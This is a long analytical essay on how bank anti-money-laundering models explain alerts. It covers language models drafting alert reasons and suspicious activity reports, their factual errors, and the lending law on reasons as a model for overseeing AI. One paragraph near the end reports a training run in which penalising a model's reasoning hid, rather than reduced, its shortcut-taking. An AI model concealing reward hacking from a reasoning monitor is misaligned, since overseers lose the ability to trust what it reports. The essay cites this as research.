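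Gerlings and Constantiou found no lack of trust in the model among investigators or planners. This weakens the common argument that staff will refuse to use a model without explanations. At this bank, the greater danger was that a high or low score would sway people who already accepted the model. However, the interviews show what people wanted, and the fraud experiments suggest that what people want may not improve their decisions.

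The three fraud investigators also gave interviews after the 2022 experiment. One stopped reading the explanations when they made no sense, while another checked each explanation against the data. They wanted reasons that were easy to verify, a record of how accurate earlier explanations had been, and everything important on one screen. They also wanted to see whether a reason matched their team's past decisions. A bank should be wary of the last request, because the model and the team may share a mistake, which a match would then seem to confirm.

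### When agreement trains the next model

Jesus and colleagues gave the three investigators some of the same purchases to measure how well they agreed. They used Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.41 with only the transaction data, −0.02 with the score added and 0.53 with LIME. The investigators agreed with each other most when they had LIME's explanations, even though they were right slightly less often than with the data alone. The same input appeared in 90% of those explanations, which may have pushed everyone toward the same answer. The agreement figures are rough because only about an eighth of the purchases were shared.

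The problem grows when a bank trains its next model on the dispositions. Suppose the model treats 40% of alerts about cash-heavy cafés as worth escalating, while a careful review without the score would escalate only 20%. The model's error is 20 percentage points. Investigators give a weight of w to the model and 1 − w to their own review, and the next model learns the share they escalated. Then

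next error = w × current error

| | Equal weight (w = 0.5) | Mostly the model (w = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of alerts that staff escalate at first | 30% | 38% |
| Gap between model and staff at first | 10 points | 2 points |
| Model's error after three retrainings | 2.5 points | 14.6 points |

The error is more persistent at the bank with the smaller gap. If investigators always followed the model, agreement would be perfect and the error would never shrink. Persuasive reason codes would raise w and make the error more persistent. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that someone reviews every alert, even those with low scores.

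*KONTOGRAPH* (2026) uses a simulation to show how incomplete labels distort comparisons between models. Only 14.5% of the criminal payments ever received a confirmed label, and payments in evasive schemes received one about half as often as payments in standard schemes. A model that is good at finding evasive schemes would therefore score lower than it should. A similar problem can arise when investigators write reports. *Co-Investigator AI* (2025) describes software that drafts reports and improves them using investigators' edits. This is useful when the edits correct mistakes, but an investigator who trusts the draft will leave its mistakes uncorrected.

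The simplest protection is to send a random sample of alerts to investigators who see neither the score nor the reasons. The bank can use their dispositions to test each new model, and compare them with those of investigators who see both to measure how strongly the model influences staff. The sample should include alerts that the model would have closed.

### How large a trial would have to be

Suppose investigators who see only the score reach the correct disposition 80% of the time, and the bank wants to know whether reasons raise this to 85%. It accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference where none exists and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of dispositions it needs in each group is

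n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The first bracket depends on the two chosen risks, and the second measures how much the results vary. Because the difference is squared, halving it quadruples the number required. Jesus and colleagues planned their 300 purchases per method to detect a difference of 15 points. Detecting a difference of five points would take about nine times as many.

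The formula applies to independent dispositions, but some investigators are stricter or more skilled than others. If each investigator reviews m alerts and the correlation among an investigator's results is ρ, the bank has to multiply n by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 25 alerts per investigator and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 2.2, so each group needs about 2,000 dispositions, or 80 investigators.

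*Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (2025) reports a trial fairly close to this size in a related field. The trial gave 167 security staff a queue of 25 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. One group of 52 saw the emails in random order. A second group of 56 saw them in an order set by an AI, along with its verdicts and short reasons. The other 59 saw the same order without knowing that an AI had set it. Comparing the last two groups separates the effect of the AI's advice from that of the queue order. To learn what the reasons add, a bank would need another group that saw verdicts but no reasons. Amarasinghe and colleagues criticize a well-known test of SHAP for lacking such a group. That test, with five anesthesiologists, compared the whole system only with doctors working alone.

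A bank that cares most about missed laundering needs an even larger trial. If one alert in ten is truly suspicious, each group needs about 9,000 alerts to include 900 suspicious ones, even before allowing for differences between investigators. The bank could raise the share of suspicious alerts in the sample, but investigators may then expect more crime than usual and decide differently. This is one possible reason for the odd results of the 2021 fraud test. Someone also has to establish the correct decision for each alert. The best available standard is probably the judgment of a panel of senior investigators who see the full file but not the score.

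Few banks can spare 160 investigators for a trial. A smaller trial could have each investigator review some alerts with explanations and others without, which would largely cancel out the differences between people. If each reviewed 50 alerts, split evenly, 36 investigators could supply 900 dispositions in each condition. However, habits they learn from the explanations may carry over to the alerts without them.

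The methods chapter of Bagashvili's *AI for Anti-Money Laundering* (2025) describes this kind of design, in which 52 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank each did two tasks with a language model's help and two without. The abstract instead describes five tasks and two separate groups. In either case, the study shows that a bank can persuade its compliance staff to take part in an experiment. But the tasks included reviewing a contract in a foreign language and checking a new customer's background, so the experiment tested an AI assistant, not explanations of alerts.

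## Can a language model write the reasons?

The staff at the Georgian bank used a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, as a general assistant. A bank can also have a language model write the reasons. The model can turn the attributions behind a score into prose for the investigator, recommend a disposition and cite evidence for it, or draft the narrative of a suspicious activity report (SAR). *Suspicious activity reporting (SAR)*, documentation from the software vendor DataRobot, treats the summary of an alert and the final report as separate texts. The investigator makes a decision after the summary and before the report.

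It makes sense to separate explanations of a score from SARs, because an explanation has to match the model's attributions, while a SAR has to match what the customer did. In published tests, good language models copy figures accurately most of the time, but they are less reliable about whether a fact counted for or against the customer.

### From credits to sentences

*Detection, Attribution, Narration* describes OCBC's system, the best-documented of this kind at a bank. The bank built its scoring model with LightGBM, a program that combines many decision trees. It trained the model on customers whose money the police had seized or whom investigators had confirmed as mules, as well as on cleared and unlabeled customers. For each customer, the system gives a language model the ten largest SHAP credits, along with each input's meaning, the customer's value for it, and its median and 90th percentile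 across all cases.

The language model must return a list of red flags, each with a reason and the names of the inputs that support it. It is instructed to cite only the ten inputs and not to speculate. It runs on OCBC's own hardware, so customer data never leaves the bank.

An earlier version showed investigators a chart of the credits. They found it slow to read, partly because they had to know how developers had defined each input. The prose instead uses phrases such as "a sudden spike in inflows relative to the account's longer-term baseline".

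OCBC compared three language models on 20 confirmed money-mule cases. Evaluators scored each text from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written it.

| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fit with known typologies | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usefulness for the write-up | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
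| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

The bank chose GPT-OSS-120B. All three models tended to exaggerate SHAP values, occasionally by a factor of ten, and to misread the ratios of incoming to outgoing money. A tenfold error is serious because OCBC's credits are in log-odds. If the text gives a credit of 0.34 as 3.4, the input seems to multiply the odds that the customer is a mule by 30 instead of 1.4.

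Only the first row measures whether the text matches its source. A text scores well on typologies if each red flag resembles a known kind of mule behavior. The model's most influential input is the customer's age, which is not a typology, so a text that faithfully put age first would lose points.

### What OCBC's figures leave out

The yield was 89% in the month of live use, against 61% for the old rules, which implies about 269 confirmed mules instead of 129. OCBC reports a 60% gain beyond its existing reviews, a figure that probably leaves out customers other checks would have caught.

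These numbers measure the scoring model and the prose together. Investigators could see the prose when they confirmed the alerts, so persuasive text could have raised the yield by itself. To test this, OCBC would have to hide the prose for a random half of the alerts and have someone other than the investigators establish the correct dispositions.

The 20 test cases were also all real mules. Investigators did not confirm about 33 of the month's 302 alerts, and a convincing explanation can do the most harm in those cases. The prompt adds to this risk because it calls for red flags that explain the score, and the required format has no stated place for facts in the customer's favor, although the ten credits can include some.

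Investigators liked the texts, which they said took less effort than the charts and pointed to warning signs they didn't usually monitor, outside the transactions themselves. They could also spend a few weeks closely watching accounts that looked risky but had so far moved little money. OCBC did not measure whether the texts made their decisions faster or more accurate, and the fraud experiments with SHAP and LIME showed that investigators can feel more confident without making better decisions.

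### Facts that count the wrong way

People mix up the direction of a credit too, and the OCBC paper seems to contain an example. It reports that low transaction activity and small incoming amounts push SHAP values down, and concludes that inactive accounts are a stronger sign of a mule than busy ones. But the paper defines a negative value as one that lowers the estimated probability, so inactivity made customers look less like mules.

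One of the two generated texts that OCBC published may contain the same mistake, since it lists a "relatively low total transaction value" among the grounds for suspicion, but the paper doesn't give the customer's credits needed to check. The other text describes the customer as having been around for "over 32 years" and suggests an attempt to misuse established accounts. The 32 is probably the customer's age, which the model weights heavily, although the model also has an input for how long someone has been with the bank. If so, the language model misreported the customer's age as time with the bank and based the suggested motive on that error. Investigators confirmed both customers as mules, but a correct disposition doesn't show that the explanation was correct.

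In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) measured how common such errors are outside banking alerts. They had five language models explain each of 400 unfavorable predictions about borrowers, employees, students and law school applicants, using the prediction's three largest SHAP values. A separate language model then extracted every value, direction and rank from the explanations, and they compared these with the originals. They checked 100 extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct.

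| Language model | Values correct | Directions correct | Ranks correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

Of the errors about whether a fact helped or hurt the person, 86% presented a helpful fact as a reason against them. Van den Bulck and colleagues call this a "plausible falsehood". For Saudi employees, one to five years of experience always improved the result, but GPT-4o mini described it as a drawback in 37 of 39 cases. In the third of student cases where all three facts pointed toward passing, both Mistral models described strengths as problems, for instance by mentioning past "challenges" to students who had never failed a class.

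*How good is my story?* (2024) had found signs of the same tendency by giving language models altered SHAP tables. The most common errors concerned a student's past failures. The altered table could make failing look helpful, and the language models changed it back. A person might do the same, but a validator reads attributions partly to find relationships that make no sense, and a language model that corrects them hides the fault.

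In the example from SAS, being a cash-intensive business lowered the score. A language model that associates cash with laundering could instead list it as a reason for the café's alert, and the investigator would miss a fact that points to an innocent explanation.

The more reasons a text gives, the more likely it is to contain at least one such error. If the model gets the direction of each reason right 98.6% of the time and errors are independent, all ten reasons in a text will be right with probability 0.986¹⁰ ≈ 0.87, so about one text in eight will contain a reversed reason. The real share may be lower because errors cluster on a few inputs. Newer models will probably do better, but a bank that keeps its data in-house may be running a smaller model.

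Language models also mention facts that the scoring model never used. Van den Bulck and colleagues told the models that the students' health had played no part in the prediction. GPT-4o mini still mentioned health for 28% of the students in poorer health, and in nearly half of its mentions of health, it said that health had affected the result. Removing the health information from the prompt almost eliminated these mentions. A bank should likewise withhold a customer's nationality from the language model if the score didn't depend on it.

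Software can catch many of these errors before anyone reads the text. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes a system in which one component extracts the rank, direction and value of each input from a draft and compares them with the SHAP table. Another component then returns the errors to the language model for correction. A bank can also avoid these errors by filling in fixed phrases with the customer's figures, as in "Money leaves quickly: $126,000 wired out within 48 hours". When there are only two or three reasons to give, generated prose probably adds little.

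### Recommending a disposition

A language model can also read the café's file and recommend closing or escalating the alert. The reasons are then the language model's own account of its recommendation, so there may be no attributions to compare them with.

Such accounts can be wrong. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested language models on financial tables and found cases where a model reported that an input raised its prediction, although SHAP showed that the input strongly lowered it. For Gemma-2-9B, a small model, asking for a rationale increased agreement between the model's accounts and SHAP only from 50.0% to 57.2%. The paper suggests that these accounts depend more on what an input's name implies than on how the input behaves in the data.

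*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* proposes a way to make recommendations easier to check. A search tool first collects a small set of evidence. For the café, this could be the bank's policy on structuring, the declared takings, the rule that raised the alert, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item gets an identifier. The language model must recommend a disposition, cite at least one item in every paragraph, and list contradicting or missing evidence separately. A verifier sends the text back for correction if it cites an item that doesn't exist or gives a figure or date that conflicts with the evidence.

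The verifier can't determine whether the recommendation depended on the cited evidence, so the system also runs counterfactual checks. It might remove the café's quick wires from the file and test whether the recommendation changes, or delete the record of declared takings and test whether the language model stops relying on that record.

The researchers built the test mainly on 20,000 synthetic alerts modeled on data from the Danish bank Spar Nord, and also used simulated payment networks.

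| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalated alerts that were suspicious | 31% | 49% | 53% |
| Suspicious alerts that it escalated | 60% | 73% | 75% |
| Citations of items that exist | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that the cited item supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Coherent response when key evidence is removed | 39% | 57% | 76% |
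| Rate of numerical errors | 11% | 6% | 3% |

Most of the improvement comes from retrieving evidence. The full system also did somewhat better than a graph neural network without a language model, which reached 46% and 71% on the first two rows.

About one sentence in eight still lacked support, even though the cited item only had to contain the same names and figures. "Oakline Trading wired $126,000 to the café" would pass, although the café sent the money to Oakline. The counterfactual checks can also miss a reason, because the language model proposes the changes to test based on the reasons it has already given. If it relied on the owner's surname without saying so, nobody would test the surname.

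The design is worth copying, but the evidence for it is weak. The paper doesn't name the language models, give margins of error or separate the results for the two kinds of synthetic data. It describes a test with conflicting evidence, which investigators routinely face, but reports no result for that test.

### Drafting the report

*Co-Investigator AI* began with the simplest approach, giving general language models the raw case data and asking for a SAR narrative. This worked for simple cases. But in cases with several suspects and long transaction histories, the models invented transactions and conversations, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took up all the time the software had saved.

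The developers then divided the work among several components. Their system masks customers' personal details and uses tree-based models to suggest the type of crime, while separate components analyze details such as locations and payment volumes. A language model writes the draft, and another component checks the draft's amounts, dates and identities against the source data. An investigator edits the result.

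Six investigators at a financial technology company rated the drafts 3.52 out of 5 for completeness and 3.06 out of 5 for time saved. The paper divides these ratings by five and reports that the drafts are 70% complete and save around 61% of the time. The 61% figure is a rescaled rating, not a measurement of time, and the same method would report a 20% saving if investigators gave every draft the lowest possible rating.

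Commercial systems have spread quickly in 2026. FIS (2026), a large supplier of banking software, announced in May that it was building an investigation agent with Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and that BMO and Amalgamated Bank were taking part. FIS promised investigations in minutes and better SAR narratives. It opened the agent to all American banks in October, according to FinTech Global's *FIS opens AML agent to non-clients as alert volumes soar* (2026). Anthropic says that every conclusion links to its source data and that the investigator makes every decision, in a statement quoted in FX News Group's *FIS collaborates with Anthropic to bring agentic AI to banking*. NICE Actimize's *A Step-by-Step Look at How Agentic AI Increases AML Investigation Productivity* (2026) describes a rival product that fills in the SAR's fields and writes its narrative.

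Some well-publicized deployments are for different tasks. *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime* (Crosman, 2026) reports the Omaha bank's claim that AI agents halve the time its staff need to research alerts. A case study by Verafin, which supplies the agents, reports the 50% reduction for sanctions alerts and for enhanced due diligence, the closer checks banks make on riskier customers. At Bank of Singapore, an agent drafts reports on where clients' wealth came from, and relationship managers revise them, according to Finextra's *Bank of Singapore deploys agentic AI tool to automate source of wealth*. These are useful precedents for having staff edit generated text, but they don't show how accurate a generated SAR is. No supplier appears to have published an error rate for its narratives.

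Officials at AUSTRAC, Australia's FIU, urged several banks to use AI more carefully and reportedly reprimanded one in private, according to The Decoder's *Australia's financial regulator warns banks against flooding it with AI-generated suspicious activity*. Katie Miller, AUSTRAC's deputy chief executive, did not want a flood of "low-quality" reports full of data but with little intelligence value. Banks have an incentive to file too many reports because they mainly risk penalties for reporting too little, and drafting software reduces the work of writing an unnecessary one. According to Thomson Reuters, American banks and businesses filed a record 4.1 million new SARs in 2025, almost 8% more than the year before, not counting follow-up reports on continuing activity.

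### How errors add up

American banks have to choose most of their own safeguards for generated text. The April 2026 guidance on models excludes generative AI, and regulators have signaled that the technology changes too fast for definitive guidance, according to *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026).

An investigator who reads generated prose about a score depends on the scoring model, the attribution method and the language model all at once. Suppose the score is right about the customer 90% of the time, the attributions include what drove it 90% of the time, and the prose reports them correctly 87% of the time. If the errors are independent, everything is right in

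0.90 × 0.90 × 0.87 ≈ 0.70

of alerts. Perfect prose would raise this only to 0.81. Each safeguard tests one link, so a bank needs to know which one.

| Link | Example of an error | Safeguard that tests it |
|---|---|---|
| Customer to score | An innocent café scores 0.85 | Review by investigators who see neither score nor reasons |
| Score to attribution | The credits miss the input that mattered | Change the cited inputs and run the scoring model again |
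| Attribution to prose | A mitigating fact becomes a red flag | Extract each claim and compare it with the SHAP table |
| Evidence to recommendation | The language model would escalate the alert whatever the file contained | Change or remove evidence and run the language model again |
| Records to SAR narrative | The report has a wrong date, amount or recipient | Compare each claim with the transactions and the case file |

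A written explanation can match the SHAP table even if the attributions are misleading or the customer is innocent. A check can also miss errors that are already in the material it uses for comparison. The checking component in *Co-Investigator AI* compares drafts partly with the output of other components, so if a draft repeated an error from that output, the match would look like confirmation. Using a second language model as a judge has a similar weakness, because it may tend to treat the same things as suspicious as the first model does.

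OCBC relies on its prompt and on periodic expert review. If 5% of the texts contained a serious error, a review of 20 would find none about 36% of the time, even if the experts never overlooked one. Software can compare the values and directions in every text with the SHAP table. Experts could then focus on invented motives, such as the supposed misuse of established accounts, which software can't check this way because the table contains no motives. The bank should also store the original credits with the prose, and validators should read the credits.

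### A sound narrative that doesn't describe the model

For a SAR, the bank can write the narrative without using the scoring model or its attributions. A narrative about the café's deposits and wires can be sound even if the score came mainly from the age of the account. The police can check the payments against the bank's records, and those facts support the suspicion whatever made the software select the café. Law360's *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* notes that a SAR must be accurate and complete to be useful to law enforcement. A bank can meet both conditions without knowing why the score was high.

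A language model can write the reasons only if it drafts from transactions and documents that the investigator has verified. If it drafts from the alert's text instead, a phrase like "over 32 years" can end up in the report, and a detective reading it cannot tell that it came from a misread input.

A draft can also mislead even when every figure in it is right. It might list the deposits and wires but omit that Ms. Doe told the branch manager about a catering job. Or it might state that she "refused" to provide an invoice when the file shows only that she didn't provide one. Software that compares names and amounts would pass both drafts. The investigator has to check separately that the narrative includes the customer's explanation and any evidence against the suspicion.

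A language model can also make the bank's own file misleading by supplying a better reason for suspicion than the one the investigator had, such as a similarity to a known laundering scheme that the investigator never considered. The new reason may make the report more useful, but an auditor who relied on it would misunderstand why the investigator made the decision. To prevent this, the investigator can write one sentence on why the activity is suspicious before asking for a draft. For the café, that sentence might be "She took in six times the cash she declared, wired almost all of it abroad within two days, and could not name the catering client."

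## Is banking a precedent for overseeing other opaque AI decisions?

Ms. Doe, the café's owner, will never see the sentence the investigator wrote or the report that follows it. If the same bank had refused her a loan, it would have had to tell her why. So American banks have two very different duties to give reasons, and lawmakers who want to oversee AI in hiring, housing or public benefits could copy either one.

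The lending duty is the better model for decisions about individuals, because the person affected can check the reasons. Under the duty to report suspicion, banks give useful reasons to the police but none to the customer, and the duty relies on a kind of supervision that few other industries have. Neither duty guarantees that the stated reasons are the ones that led to the decision.

### Reasons for refusing a loan

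The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Since Congress amended it in 1976, it has also required lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. The detailed rules are in Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers. A lender has 30 days to answer a complete application, and if it refuses, it can't give a low score as the only reason.

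The official interpretation of these rules, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, requires reasons that "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender may not leave out a principal factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. But the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted, so "length of residence" is enough. The CFPB considers listing more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

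The reasons in a suspicious activity report (SAR) must make sense to a detective, but they may have nothing to do with the model's score. This is almost the reverse of the standard for lenders, who must give reasons that are faithful to the model even if they seem odd to the applicant.

| Reasons | Who reads them | What they must match | What the reader can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of a refused loan | The applicant | The factors the lender actually used | Correct a mistake, improve their credit or complain |
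| SAR narrative | The FIU and the police | What the customer did | Start or advance an investigation |
| Model documents and notes on closed alerts | Examiners and independent testers | How the bank's controls work | Find missed reports and faults in the model |

A lender can meet its duty with reasons that are not very helpful. An applicant who reads "number of accounts" doesn't know whether to open or close one. Congress seems to have hoped for more helpful reasons. *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*, in Consumer Compliance Outlook, quotes legislative history that gives the examples of a short residence in the area and a recent change of job, which at least show the applicant what was wrong.

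### The withdrawn circulars on algorithms

The CFPB's circular *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022) applied these rules to machine learning. It concluded that lenders may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not defend itself by saying that its technology was "too complicated or opaque to understand". In a footnote, the CFPB wrote that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, and that lenders must be able to validate them, which may be impossible for less interpretable models. A second circular, in 2023, covered the sample forms that lenders use for adverse action notices.

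The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*). According to the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025), the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents that day because it objected to guidance that burdens industry, and it did not criticize any particular document. NCLC notes that the statutes, regulations and official interpretations did not change. As a consumer advocate, it has an interest in reading the withdrawal narrowly, but it is right on this point, because the accuracy requirement comes from the official interpretation, not the circulars.

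The CFPB amended Regulation B itself in April 2026. Orrick's *CFPB finalizes amendments to Regulation B, eliminating disparate-impact liability provisions* (2026) lists three principal changes, none of them to the rules on notices. So a lender with an opaque model still has to give accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have a current federal document warning them about post-hoc explanations, and the bureau has said it does not intend to prioritize enforcing the guidance it withdrew.

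### What a bank may tell a customer it has reported

FinCEN's *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which four other regulators joined on September 2, explains why a bank must keep a SAR secret from the customer. Disclosure could warn suspects, discourage banks from reporting, and endanger the people who file SARs.

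Although the report itself is secret, a bank may discuss the facts behind it, such as the dates, amounts and parties of the transactions. It may also tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud or other suspicious activity. A customer who knows the system may guess from this that the bank filed a report. The regulators accept that risk, since disclosing the facts alone does not count as revealing a report.

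The statement grew out of a 2025 request for comments on payment fraud. Commenters asked how banks could be open with customers without breaking the law. Morrison Foerster sees the statement as a sign that regulators want banks to be more forthcoming. However, the regulators created no new requirement, so banks can still choose not to give an explanation.

### Closing the café's account

Suppose the bank reports the café and then decides to close its account. It could write any of these letters:

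- "We have decided to close your account."
- "We are closing your account because you deposited $131,000 in cash in 30 days, after telling us to expect $20,000 a month, and wired $126,000 to Oakline Trading."
- "We are closing your account because we reported your transactions to FinCEN."

The third letter is illegal. The other two are allowed, and the choice between them matters a great deal if the bank is wrong.

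Suppose the catering job was real. Ms. Doe mentioned it to the branch manager but had no invoice with her and didn't realize how much it mattered. From the second letter, she can see which payments she has to account for. With only the first, she would have to guess, and she might think the problem was a bounced check. The bank could also have made a mistake in its own records, for example by confusing Oakline Trading with another company of the same name. Ms. Doe is probably the person best placed to notice that, but only if she knows that Oakline is the issue.

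An uncorrected mistake can also affect other customers, because some banks use past account closures as examples of suspicious behavior when they train a model. Suppose a bank closes 1,000 accounts and 200 of those customers did nothing wrong. If the bank told everyone the facts and half of the innocent customers could clear themselves, it would reopen 100 accounts. The share of mistakes among the closures used to train the next model would then fall from 20% to 11%.

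When a bank is closing an account anyway, explaining the facts will usually help an honest customer more than a launderer. There is still a good argument for saying little, because a launderer who gets the second letter learns which behavior attracted attention, and at the next bank may declare higher takings or leave the money in the account longer. But closing the account is already a warning, and the letter describes only payments that the customer made, without giving a score, threshold or list of model inputs. Silence is easier to justify if the police are still investigating and the customer doesn't yet know that anyone has noticed.

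The law treats the café's credit and deposit accounts inconsistently. Ending an existing credit account counts as an adverse action under the lending rules, which also cover business credit. If the bank used the same evidence to cancel the café's credit line and close its deposit account, it would generally have to give Ms. Doe reasons only for canceling the credit line. The September statement suggests that a bank can give such reasons safely. "Cash deposits far above declared takings" would be a specific reason that doesn't reveal a report.

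Without such a right, a customer may have to go to court to learn anything. Jayesh Shah won the chance to make HSBC prove its suspicion at trial, but he had to bring a lawsuit that a café could hardly afford.

### The argument for copying the lending rules

The 2022 circular summarizes why Congress and the courts wanted lenders to give reasons. Lenders who know they will have to explain a decision are less likely to discriminate. Applicants who learn the reasons can correct wrong information or work on their credit. Congress also expected more competition among lenders. Most of these arguments apply equally to tenants and job applicants rejected by software. Giving reasons also doesn't require an organization to publish its code, since a person can correct a wrong address or a missing diploma without knowing how the model works.

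The duty to give reasons may also influence which models organizations choose. Before refusing anyone, a lender must check that it can give accurate reasons, and if it can't, it must change the model or stop using it. This is the strongest argument for copying the rules, because it affects the decisions as well as the letters explaining them.

Lenders have worked under these rules for decades, including with scoring systems, which shows that the duty is workable. It is less clear whether the duty achieves its aims. As evidence of the benefits, the CFPB cites court opinions and a Senate report, not measurements of how many applicants corrected a mistake or how much discrimination the notices prevented.

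Individual reasons also can't reveal a pattern across applicants. Suppose a lender correctly tells hundreds of applicants that it refused them because of "length of residence", and most of them belong to an ethnic group whose members move more often. The effect on the group would show up only in statistics on all applicants. The April 2026 amendments make this gap more important because, according to Orrick, they removed the provisions of Regulation B that supported liability for disparate impact (harm to a protected group from a rule that looks neutral). An overseer of AI decisions would need group statistics as well as individual reasons.

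### Reasons composed afterwards

The main objection is that people and machines can both produce reasons after the decision. Suppose a loan officer refuses an applicant out of dislike, then searches the file for a justification and writes "length of employment" because the applicant has been in the same job for only eleven months. The statement is true, and the officer did look at the applicant's job history, but the officer also approved three other people with equally short employment that week.

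For decisions made by people, the CFPB asks that the reasons relate to factors the decision-maker actually reviewed. The loan officer's notice seems to pass that test. Bank investigators who are asked to explain an escalation may likewise, without any dishonesty, give the most persuasive fact in the file instead of the one that first made them suspicious.

Overseers can reasonably hold a model to a stricter standard than a loan officer because a model is easier to test. A validator can change an applicant's length of employment and run the model again, but nobody can make a loan officer decide again without remembering the first decision. Overseers could also use the test results to question human decisions.

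A related objection is that a demand for acceptable reasons may change only the wording. If auditors keep criticizing a bank for citing customers' ages, the bank could remove age from the model, but removing it from the list of reason codes would be easier. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a parallel in a small training run. A penalty on a model's written reasoning made talk of shortcuts 61% rarer, but the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

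The lending rules are a partial precedent. They require a lender to disclose a principal factor even when it looks strange, so an odd reason is not in itself a violation. An overseer of other AI systems could likewise ask separately whether the organization reported the real factor and whether the law should allow it to use that factor. This works less well when the factor is illegal, because an honest notice would then admit a violation. In those cases the overseer has to test the system directly.

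Overseers can also check whether a new demand for reasons has changed any decisions. They could run 1,000 past applications through the system as it was before the demand and as it is now, then count how many decisions and stated reasons differ. If the reasons changed in 300 cases and the decision in none, the organization has probably just rewritten its letters.

### What other industries could copy

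One of the most useful lending rules covers decisions shared by software and people. If a scoring system rejects an application, the lender's reasons must come from that system. If the application passes scoring and a person then refuses it, the reasons must come from that person's review. If the score is borderline and a person decides, the reasons must come from both the system and the review.

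Employers could use the same rule. Suppose software screens 1,000 job applications and passes 50 to a recruiter, who hires one person. The recruiter can explain 49 of the rejections. The other 950 applicants need an explanation of why the software rejected them, and the employer can't satisfy them by saying a person makes every hiring decision. In a bank, the rule would separate alerts that a model closes from those an investigator closes.

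The September statement also distinguishes the facts about a person from the method of detection, a distinction that would transfer well. An online marketplace that suspends a seller for suspected fraud could list the orders that caused concern while keeping its fraud score secret. The seller could then show that the goods had arrived, and other sellers would learn little about how to avoid detection.

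Both ideas work best when a model uses facts that people can name. An applicant can understand "length of residence" and check it. A model that scores a video interview may rely on thousands of tiny features of the picture and sound that no short phrase would describe accurately. A strict version of the lending rule would bar employers from using such a model to reject people. Lawmakers may want that result, but they should choose it deliberately, since it could also rule out some models that are more accurate than the people they replace.

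### What depends on bank supervision

The secrecy around SARs is tolerable partly because examiners and independent testers can inspect the bank's confidential files. Most employers and landlords have no regular examiner. If a landlords' association set up a secret system for reporting suspicious tenants, outsiders might have no way to discover that half the reports were wrong. The duty to explain loan refusals depends less on supervisors, because every refused applicant receives the reasons and can object to them.

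Even in banking, supervision protects the customer less than it seems to. Banks mainly risk penalties for reporting too little, so an examiner who reviews the café's file is likely to ask whether the bank should have reported sooner. The rules on SARs don't make anyone responsible for checking whether the bank closed an honest business's account. In 2026 the bank regulators adopted rules, mentioned in the FinCEN statement, that stop them from pressing banks to drop customers because of their political or religious views. But those rules restrain the regulators, so Ms. Doe can't use them to challenge a decision the bank made by itself.

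Banking has no reviewer whose job is to find people who were wrongly suspected, so a government that wanted to keep the reasons for decisions secret in another field would need to add one. The reviewer could take a random sample of closed accounts each year, read the confidential files, and ask the customers about the transactions without revealing whether the bank had filed a report. If many customers could document a legitimate reason for their transactions, such as a catering contract, the reviewer could order the bank to reopen their accounts and correct the examples it uses to train its model.
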